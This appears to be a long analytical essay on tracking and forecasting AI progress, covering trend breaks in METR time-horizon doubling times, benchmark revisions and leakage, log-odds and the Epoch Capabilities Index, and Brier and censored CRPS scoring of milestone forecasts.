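OpenAI's success rate of roughly 9% on about 4,000 problems depends on what counts as a success. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems counted as successes and special cases for another 27%. Of the 372, 42% came with complete computer-checkable proofs.

| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
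| --- | --- | --- |
| Any result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| Claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete computer-checkable proof | about 156 | 3.9% |

None of these percentages includes a unit of time. The number of problems AI solves in a month is the number it attempts multiplied by its success rate. If OpenAI had posed 400 similar problems, the model would have solved about 37, and if it had posed 8,000, the model would have solved about 740. The count would have differed by a factor of 20, even though the model was equally capable in both cases.

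The number of attempts can rise quickly because attempts are cheap. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that most results came from a single prompt and that OpenAI could have tried much harder. A larger budget could therefore raise the number of attempts and the success rate.

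Success rates are also hard to extrapolate. OpenAI gave a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement, and the drop to 9% within weeks is more likely to reflect different problems than a decline in AI's mathematical ability. The 9% can't be carried forward either, because this model has already failed on the roughly 3,600 remaining problems and its success rate on a second pass would probably be lower.

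A tracker should measure ability by giving successive models the same problems with the same budget and comparing their success rates. To forecast how many problems will be solved next year, it also needs to estimate how many attempts people will make and how many suitable problems are left. The October release supplies one success rate, for one model at one date, which is a useful starting point for a schedule but doesn't show how fast success rates are changing.

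### Finding a break in a trend

A trend can change in two ways. It can jump to a higher level and continue at the old slope, or it can become steeper. With t for the date and τ for the date of the break, a line that allows both is

y = a + bt before τ, and y = a + bt + c + e(t − τ) after it

Here y is the logarithm of a time horizon, or any score that rises roughly in a straight line. The jump is c and the change in slope is e. A jump alone moves all subsequent scheduled dates earlier by c/b. If the slope increases, the lead over the old schedule keeps growing.

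A line with a break always fits past data at least as well as a line without one, because it has more parameters to adjust. Choosing the break date after looking at the chart improves the fit further. One remedy is to use a criterion that penalizes each extra parameter. Another is to hide the most recent data, fit the curves to the rest and see which predicts the hidden data best.

Epoch AI tested how well past trends predicted later progress and found that three of its four capability measures had sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors on later data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each fit. Epoch also checked whether removing a single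 data point would change which curve performed best.

The best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, with both a one-time jump and a steeper slope. But several steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The forecasts differ greatly, because progress continues at a new constant rate after a single break but keeps speeding up on an accelerating curve.

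How often companies release models can also distort the test. If each new model is one data point, a year with more releases gets more weight and can look like a year of faster progress. Epoch repeated its analysis with daily values interpolated between releases, and its main conclusions held.

The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Companies have trained their models heavily on such tasks, so the faster trend is a poor basis for scheduling milestones like organizing a wedding. The fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

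Separating a jump from a change in slope is harder when only a few models come after the break, as in METR's study of Anthropic, published in November 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models rule out the explanation that the whole change was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, but thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could reach that conclusion.

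They don't rule out a mixture. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fitted the same chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, and found that this matched the data quite well. On a schedule based on the old trend, each year from now on would cover about 23 months of progress at 1.9 times the old speed, just under 20 months at 1.63 times, and 12 months if there had only been a jump.

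The old slope is uncertain too. METR cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to the normal rate. An earlier baseline would help settle this, but Anthropic has few comparable models from before 2023.

### METR's doubling times

Forecasters extrapolate METR's time horizons more often than any other trend, and the estimated doubling time has roughly halved since METR first published it. In March 2025 it was about seven months, based on models from 2019 onward. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put it at about 3.6 months. The first figure covers six years and the second covers recent progress, so the fall alone doesn't show when the trend changed.

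METR gave a more direct comparison in January 2026, when it fitted the trend to different periods with both its old and its revised set of tasks:

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Fits that start in later years give shorter doubling times, as one would expect if progress had sped up, but they include fewer models. For models from 2023 onward, the 95% range for the doubling time on the revised tasks was 107 to 161 days. METR gave no range for models from 2024.

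Errors in how METR measures the length of tasks affect the doubling time less than the choice of period does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. However, METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which could bias the slope.

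The choice of period has a large effect on scheduled dates. Take as the milestone a 50% time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. The milestone is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings away. Someone drawing the schedule in January 2026 would have got these dates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Scheduled date for 160 hours | Horizon expected in late November 2026 |
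| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2019 | 196 days | July 2028 | 19 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | August 2027 | 36 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | February 2027 | 90 hours |

Changing the first year of the fit moves the milestone by 17 months. The 95% range for the middle row covers only about eight months, from May 2027 to January 2028, and excludes both of the other dates. A confidence interval is calculated for one chosen period, so it doesn't include the uncertainty about which period to choose.

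Trends fitted to very short periods give extreme results. In *AGI Progress Journal* in February 2026, the blogger akimakimov fitted a trend to only the previous six months and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. From the same starting point, that trend reaches 160 hours in July 2026 and about 1,300 hours by late November. METR's November report put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

The last model in a short series strongly affects the estimated doubling time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. Those two models alone imply a doubling time of about two months. But the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean no growth since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

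### Going back to the old trend or adopting the new one

When recent results run ahead of a long-run trend, a forecaster can treat them as a temporary burst and expect the old trend to return, or take the recent trend as the new schedule. Expecting the old trend to return is reasonable because long-run trends have survived many earlier bursts, and a fit to recent data relies on few models. But if something has permanently changed how companies develop AI, a schedule based on the long-run average will be too slow.

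In early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, but expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Its argument was that companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all computing, it can't keep growing faster than the total.

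The predicted slowdown had not shown up in METR's estimates by November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027 and may still come true. METR's latest estimate is a doubling time of about 110 days, or 3.6 months, which is almost exactly tenfold growth a year. Anyone who returned to the seven-month trend in early 2026 would have used a doubling time nearly twice as long. Adopting the fastest trend would also have been a mistake, but a smaller one. The latest estimate falls between the January fits for models from 2023 and from 2024.

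The horizons themselves fit the old trend better. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is between the 19 hours expected from the long-run trend and the 36 hours expected from models since 2023, and far below 90. But METR measured it on new and harder tasks, so it doesn't continue the earlier series. If it did, the rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would imply one doubling every eight months, which is implausibly slow because it is more than twice METR's own estimate of the doubling time. The doubling time is therefore probably better evidence than the horizons.

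Cotra tried both approaches within two months. Her January forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026 stayed close to the long-run trend, with a small increase in case the recent trend was faster. After Opus 4.6, she called that much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. She doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure it. Taken at face value, METR's 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast than to her second. The change of tasks makes this comparison weak evidence, but it is still a reason not to abandon a schedule because of one model's estimate with such a wide error range.

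Expecting the old rate to continue did worse at Anthropic. thezvi reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The bottom of METR's range was 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's. The OpenAI data that Naam cites suggest the opposite, but the two companies' figures measure different things, and it's quite possible that capability on well-defined tasks sped up while messier work did not.

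In mathematics, a test of the two responses came six weeks after OpenAI's October release, when a proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from another company. Until then, it would have been reasonable to suspect that the October release was a one-off, with OpenAI having saved up its results and published them together. A forecaster who had gone back to the record year's rate of four a year would have expected about 0.5 of the 100 most-discussed problems to be solved in those six weeks.

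A tracker can weight the candidate trends instead of choosing one, and use the weighted average of their probabilities as the expected curve. With equal weights on the three January trends, and ignoring the uncertainty within each, the 160-hour milestone has a one-third chance of arriving by February 2027, a two-thirds chance by the end of August 2027 and a 100% chance only by July 2028. The weights should change according to how well each trend predicts data that arrived after it was fitted. Judged by METR's November doubling time, the long-run trend should lose weight, but one more estimate is too little to choose between the other two.

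## Keeping the measurements comparable over time

METR's 27-hour time horizon from November 2026 isn't comparable with its 12-hour figure from February, because METR changed the tasks in between. Most measures of AI progress eventually have this problem. Scores can also change because the AI had more computing power, the test questions leaked, or a developer chose which results to publish. Anyone tracking progress who misses such a change will mistake it for a change in the pace of AI progress.

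### Revised tests and missing tasks

The clearest sign of a revised test is a new score for an old model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives 50% horizons on both the old and the revised tasks for several models, including these:

| Model | Old tasks | Revised tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
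| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon is 16 times GPT-4's on the old tasks and 59 times on the revised tasks. Comparing GPT-4's horizon on the old tasks with GPT-5's on the revised tasks gives 25 times, which is wrong for both sets. METR (2026) thinks the revised tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so they measure a slightly different trend.

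Forecasts made before the revision need adjusting too. Suppose a forecaster had predicted a horizon of 138 minutes for the day GPT-5 came out, on a schedule that doubles every 4.5 months. Measured on the revised tasks, AI would appear almost three months ahead of this perfect forecast. Restarting the forecast from the new figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still leave an apparent lead of 2.4 months, because the revision raised that model's horizon by only 7%. The AI Futures Project therefore adjusted for METR's revision before calculating its pace ratio of 1.04. It is safest to keep grading an old forecast on the old tasks for as long as anyone still runs them.

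Scores on OSWorld, the computer-use test, are difficult to compare over time because its developers update it continuously. Epoch AI reports that an update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks, that the developers have since changed 10% of the instructions, and that another 10% of tasks rely on live data from the web. The two scores behind the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% in the survey of forecasts for 2025 therefore come from largely different tasks.

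A score can also cover only part of a test. RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research, has seven tasks, each scored so that 0 is the performance of the starting code and 1 is a human expert's result. The survey's final figure of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro's results on only five of them. The model's average over all seven would have been 0.81 if it had made no progress on the other two, and 1.09 if it had matched the human experts on both. To reach the median forecast of 1.1, it would have had to score slightly above the experts, on average, on those two tasks.

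Dropping tasks changes the highest possible score as well. Estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks range from 1.25 to 2.53 and average 1.82. For a set of five, the average maximum could be from 1.54 to 2.03, depending on which two are dropped.

### Two starting scores for the same forecast

The survey initially gave 55% as the starting score for SWE-bench Verified. Several weeks after the survey opened, the organizers raised the figure to 71.7% to include OpenAI's o3, but some respondents were still reasoning from 55%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. AI therefore made 78% of the expected gain if measured from 55%, but only 56% if measured from 71.7%.

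Both starting scores are correct, but for different dates. Each forecast should use the starting score that was known when the forecaster made it, so a survey that stays open during a major announcement contains two forecasts, one from before the announcement and one from after.

On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, the starting and final scores came from different testers. The survey's starting score was about 24%, from OpenAI's own evaluation of o3, while the final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI. Epoch's best score for o3 was about 18.7%. The gain over the year was therefore about 17 percentage points using both testers' scores and about 22 using only Epoch's.

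### More computing power, better tools and leaked questions

An unchanged model can score higher when given more computing power. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on its index at the highest setting. At the next setting down, thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reports a tie at 62. The software around the model also affects its score. In 2026, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, by changing two settings. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other compressed long histories so it could continue working.

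Such gains count as progress if the schedule was a forecast of the best score anyone would achieve. Comparing the models themselves requires keeping the tools and budget the same.

When METR replaced its evaluation software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on the old tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of that difference may be due to chance. METR found statistically significant differences only for o3 and GPT-4o, which both did better with the old software. On the revised tasks, the old and new software gave very similar horizons.

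If questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model should do better on published questions than on similar private ones. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR (2026) recalculated the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The difference came almost entirely from four RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 succeeded on about 97% of attempts and Opus 4.5 on 25%. These few tasks added almost five hours to the longest time horizon measured at that point. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is especially good at this type of optimization problem. But comparing public and private tasks can't rule out a leak here, since all the RE-Bench tasks in METR's collection are public.

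### What developers choose to report

Developers choose which tests to include in their announcements, and thezvi considers the charts from the GPT-6.2 Astra launch somewhat selected. Even honest selection raises the average score. Suppose a developer runs a model on ten tests, each with a random error of about 3 points, and publishes the five results that most exceeded its expectations. The published scores will be about 2 points too high on average. One sign of selection is that the set of tests changes between announcements and the missing scores tend to be the weak ones.

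Companies also choose which models outsiders see. According to thezvi, including more of Anthropic's unreleased models in the company's index of benchmark results raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9 times. Both figures may be correct for the models they include, but the second can't be compared with a series built only from public models.

Outsiders often can't check the figures either. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is understandable, but the redactions mean an independent tracker can't reproduce the estimate or extend it next year.

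### Faulty questions and ceilings

If a test has errors in its answer key or questions with impossible requirements, even a perfect AI will score below 100%. The usual sign is that the best models from several companies stop just below the same score and fail the same questions. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified's questions are faulty, so the highest possible score would be around 90 to 95%. Together, models have solved 87% of the problems at least once, so the highest possible score can't be much lower than that. Epoch therefore doubts that faulty questions explain why the best score at the end of 2025 was only about 81%.

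When models approach a test's maximum score, the scores no longer separate the good from the very good. On METR's tasks, the error ranges then become wide and the horizons depend heavily on the method of analysis. In March 2026, METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Correcting one statistical mistake that month lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less.

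METR also found that a better performance can produce a shorter horizon. It changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's curve is

chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures the curve was steeper, so the 50% horizon shrank while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. If the two horizons move in opposite directions, trackers should suspect the fit before drawing conclusions about AI.

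### Why percentage points are a poor unit of progress

A percentage point doesn't represent the same amount of progress everywhere on a test. Going from 2% to 4% means solving twice as many problems, while going from 50% to 52% means solving only 4% more. Near the top, going from 96% to 98% halves the number of failures. Log-odds take account of both ends of the scale. For a score p, they are

L = ln(p/(1 − p))

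| Rise | Percentage points | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 0.71 |
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 0.08 |
| 96% to 98% | 2 | 0.71 |

By this measure, the rise from 2% to 4% is about nine times as large as the one from 50% to 52%. A gain as large as the rise from 2% to 4% would take a score of 50% to 67%.

Log-odds also change the result for SWE-bench Verified. In percentage points, AI made 78% of the expected gain from a starting score of 55%, or 56% from a starting score of 71.7%. In log-odds, those shares fall to 69% and 48% because the forecast of 88% was close to the top of the scale, where each percentage point counts for more.

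If faulty questions cap the score p at c, the formula becomes ln(p/(c − p)). The rise from 71.7% to 80.9% then corresponds to a gain of 0.51 with no cap, 0.62 with a cap of 95% and 0.82 with a cap of 90%. Assuming that every question is sound could understate the gain by more than a third.

Log-odds are less reliable at very low and very high scores, where a few questions can change them a lot. On a test with 300 questions, a rise from 2% to 4% means 12 correct answers instead of 6. This raises the log-odds by 0.71, but if the questions are a random sample of possible ones, the standard error of that difference is about 0.5, so the gain is not clearly more than chance. At exactly 0% or 100%, log-odds are infinite, so a tracker can't use them.

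### Joining many tests on one scale

Log-odds make gains on one test easier to compare, but they don't connect one test to another. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's paper introducing time horizons, explains that ordinary benchmarks can't meaningfully compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. GPT-2 would score about zero on a test hard enough to challenge o1.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, connects the tests through models that took more than one of them. It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare students who sat different papers. The index estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time, from the equation

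expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer searches for the values whose predictions come closest to all the known scores. Adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would change none of the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a model with twice the ECI of another is not twice as capable.

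In this invented example, α is fixed at 0.1 for both an old test and a new one. Model A scores 50% on the old test, which has a difficulty of 100, so Model A's ability is also 100. Model B scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability at about 120, and 12% on the new one, which puts the new test's difficulty at about 140. Model C scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is about 140. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but their abilities can be compared because Model B took both.

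Any error in B's score on the old test carries over to the estimate of C's ability. If B had scored 88% by luck and deserved 87%, the estimate would be about one point too high. If B had instead scored 98% and deserved 97%, the error would be about four points, because the old test was nearly saturated. In practice α is also unknown, so each new benchmark needs scores from at least two models of different, already known abilities, and preferably many more, with scores well away from 0% and 100%. If no model has taken both an old and a new group of tests, the data can't place the two groups on one scale.

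The equation also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. If developers train heavily for mathematics and coding, and most benchmarks test mathematics and coding, the index will rise faster than ability at other work. The estimates include selected or leaked scores without correction, and adding new benchmarks can change the scores of old models. A tracker should save a dated copy of the whole index instead of adding each month's newest score to an old list.

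Two versions of the index can also give different rates of progress. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. Because both the versions and the periods differ, the gap is not good evidence that OpenAI is progressing faster than the field.

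In November 2026, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that uses no test questions. It shows how well a model predicts unseen text before the model is trained to follow instructions or reason. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, supports the idea but notes that scores depend on the text and on how a model divides it into pieces, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Perplexity also barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training. A tracker using only perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

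Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, so none can show how much better one model is than another. This is a fair objection to ECI and log-odds, whose units are equal only within the statistical model, but it matters less for a schedule of milestones. If a forecast and a result use the same test under the same rules, we can tell whether the result came earlier or later than forecast without knowing how much capability a point represents.

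### Whether a benchmark milestone stands for real work

Even a consistent benchmark may not measure the ability people care about. Naam compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how AI performs research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. Among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% horizon, so an ECI score gives an estimated horizon for models METR hasn't tested. For OpenAI, the estimate was roughly nine hours, 33 times the horizon of about 16 minutes implied by its internal data. For Google, it was roughly six hours, 41 times the internal horizon of about 9 minutes. He puts the original *AI 2027* scenario's overestimate at more than 100 times.

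Naam acknowledges that METR and the scenario both expected a gap. METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert who already knows the area can be up to ten times faster. Accounting for that difference would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

The data for OpenAI come from the company's own reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without help. The horizons in the table below come from drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates, with the tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

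| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizon is far shorter than any task in either group. Naam used a more detailed breakdown and adjusted it for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, so the close match with his 16 minutes is partly luck. But the calculation shows how much the growth depends on the success rate. Over these seven months, the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.3-fold. At the pace METR reported in November, a 50% horizon would have grown almost fourfold. The horizon for real work therefore grew more slowly than the benchmark horizon at either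 success rate, but the difference is much larger at 80%, the rate Naam uses.

One plausible reason is that agents fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as a vague request. These failures flatten the curve, as Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks did, and keep the 80% horizon low even as agents get much better at long tasks.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. According to the Russian report, OpenAI warns that employees may have started giving agents different tasks as the models improved. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If an employee's requests were split evenly between the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to 80% of requests, the overall rate would rise to 68% without any improvement in the AI. The bias could just as easily go the other way if people gave better agents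 harder work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that success rates also varied between broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for research infrastructure.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November report also found continued exponential improvement on tasks that a computer can check, but weaker results on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

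The best reply to Naam is that the benchmark and the companies' data measure different tasks by different standards. Witkin criticizes the benchmark in *Against the METR graph*, but the differences he lists come from METR's own paper. A computer scores every METR task, no task involves working with other agents, and few limit resources or penalize mistakes. Success on these tasks means passing the scorer, while success in OpenAI's data means finishing a colleague's request unaided. A model could therefore have a horizon of nine hours by METR's standard and 16 minutes by OpenAI's without either figure being wrong.

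This reply defends METR's measurements, but it doesn't justify using them as a schedule for real work. That use depends mainly on whether the gap is stable. A constant factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which is less than two years of progress at Epoch's rate of 14 points a year. If the gap stayed at that size, real-work milestones would follow benchmark milestones after a fixed delay. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would keep lengthening the delay. The OpenAI figures support his claim, but seven months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is too little to settle it. For now, a tracker should list "an 80% horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks" and "80% success on a company's own eight-hour tasks" as two separate milestones.

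### Splicing an old series to a new one

When a test changes, the simplest way to continue the series is to measure some models on both versions and multiply the old figures by the average ratio of new to old. METR's revision shows how this can fail. The average ratio (a geometric mean) is 0.96 across the seven models with both an old and a new horizon, but 0.52 for the two versions of GPT-4 and 1.23 for the five newer models. Multiplying every old horizon by 0.96 would keep the old trend up to the splice and add a false jump after it.

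A tracker can avoid most such errors with a few steps:

1. Keep the old series and save a dated copy of it before changing anything.
2. Run at least five models on both versions, from the weakest to the strongest, with the same tools and budget. Leave out any that score close to 0% or 100%.
3. Compare the versions model by model, using ratios for time horizons and differences in log-odds for percentage scores.
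4. If the ratios or differences are similar, use their average to convert the old figures. If they change with ability, as METR's do, remeasure the old models or start a new series.
5. Convert the expected curve in the same way as the results, or keep grading old forecasts on the old test.
6. Widen the error band by the uncertainty in the conversion.
7. Mark the splice on the chart, and calculate the gap with and without the data from before it.

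## Scoring date forecasts while some milestones are still open

Once the measurements are comparable over time, a tracker can judge the forecasts. The count gap is not enough for this because errors on different milestones can cancel out. The invented list of five milestones had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the end of 2026. If AI reaches three of them, the count gap is 0.5 whether they are the three likeliest or the three least likely, even though the forecaster did well in the first case and badly in the second.

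### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score separates these two cases. Each outcome o is 1 if AI reached the milestone by the chosen date and 0 if it did not, and p is the forecast probability:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The score is (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01)/5 = 0.09 if AI reaches the three most likely milestones, and 0.57 if it reaches the three least likely. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33.

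The Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone has a 70% chance of being reached by a given date. If she says 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100%, it rises to 0.3, which is worse because lower scores are better.

A Brier score also depends on how uncertain the milestones were. Even if all five of the invented probabilities were exactly right, the score would average 0.17, and correct forecasts for milestones that each had a 50% chance would average 0.25. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasts of the same milestones at the same date.

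A calibration table groups milestones by their forecast probability and compares each group's probability with the share of its milestones that AI reached. If forecasters gave ten milestones a 30% chance each, about three should have happened. Even if those probabilities were correct and the milestones were independent, the number reached would fall outside the range from one to five about 8% of the time, so small groups provide only weak evidence of calibration. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual milestones. For example, a forecaster who gives every milestone a 30% chance will be well calibrated if AI reaches 30% of the list.

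### Scoring a whole date distribution

The Brier score uses the forecast for one date and ignores the rest of the curve. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, uses all of it. If F(s) is the forecast probability that AI reaches the milestone within s years, and AI reaches it after y years, then

CRPS = ∫₀^y F(s)² ds + ∫_y^∞ (1 − F(s))² ds

The first integral penalizes probability placed too early, and the second penalizes probability placed too late. *Countdown Regression* (Avati, Duan and colleagues, 2018) shows them as two shaded areas on a chart, both of which are zero if the forecaster put all the probability on the right date. The CRPS adds up the Brier score for a single milestone over every date, so its unit is time. For a forecaster who names one date with certainty, it is the number of years by which she was wrong.

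Here are the scores of two invented forecasters, one who spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years and one who is certain of year five:

| AI reaches the milestone after | Even spread over ten years | Certain of year five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | 0.93 years | 1 year |
| 5 years | 0.83 years | 0 years |
| 9 years | 2.43 years | 4 years |

The second forecaster wins only if she is almost exactly right. But the formula requires the date AI reached the milestone, which is unknown while the milestone is still open.

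### Early arrivals settle first

Statisticians call the date of an open milestone "censored", meaning we know only that it is later than today. If we score only the settled milestones, we will include too many early ones, because a milestone reached early can be scored as soon as it is reached, while a late one can't be scored until its deadline passes.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 20 milestones a 50% chance of being reached within ten years, with the probability spread evenly over the decade. After four years, AI has reached four milestones, exactly as many as she expected, and 16 are still open. Scoring only the four settled questions makes AI look much faster than she expected. All four resolved as yes, so her 50% seems far too cautious, and the milestones took only about two years on average, compared with her median of ten.

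Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every event's true probability. The forecasts looked too low at every check until the last deadline, when they matched the outcomes. He then looked at 2,018 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Only 35 had deadlines after the data were collected in August 2024, but including them raised the frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. All 35 had to be about events that happened, since a question can't settle before its deadline unless the event happens. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) excluded 35 Metaculus events for the same reason. It also warns against sorting forecasts by how long the event took to happen, because the short-wait group will contain too many events that came surprisingly early.

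The same bias can reveal answers when researchers test AI systems as forecasters on past questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an AI that knows the question was settled by 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, had settled early in this way.

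### Including the open milestones

The simplest remedy is to score every milestone at one common date. An open milestone then counts as "not reached by this date", which is known to be true, rather than as one that will never be reached. In the example, the forecaster gave each milestone a 20% chance of being reached within four years, and AI reached 4 of the 20 in that time, so her forecasts were perfectly calibrated at the four-year mark.

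This works only if the forecast gives a probability for the common date. If a forecaster gave only a ten-year probability, the tracker has to wait or assume how the probability builds up over the decade. Lehmann recommends excluding questions whose deadlines have not passed, even those that have already settled. Paleka and colleagues similarly keep a question only if every possible answer could be checked by the time of scoring. Both rules waste data, so Lehmann thinks it better to collect forecasts for a range of dates in the first place.

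The CRPS can also stop at a common date c. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the second integral ends at c instead of infinity. For an open milestone, only the first integral remains, from 0 to c. When the forecast spread evenly over ten years is scored after five, a milestone reached after four years scores 0.52 years and one still open scores 0.42 years.

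Stopping the clock for both kinds of milestone is important. An earlier version of the score, which Avati and colleagues proposed in 2018, stopped it only for open ones. Jonkers and colleagues note that later work showed this version need not be proper. For example, the ten-year forecaster could falsely claim that AI is certain to reach the milestone immediately after year five. If AI had reached it before then, the claim would reduce her penalty by 0.42 years, and if the milestone were still open, she would incur no penalty for it.

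A score can't measure the part of a forecast that lies after the scoring date. Two forecasters who agree up to 2030 will have identical scores that year, even if one expects all the remaining milestones by 2035 and the other by 2070.

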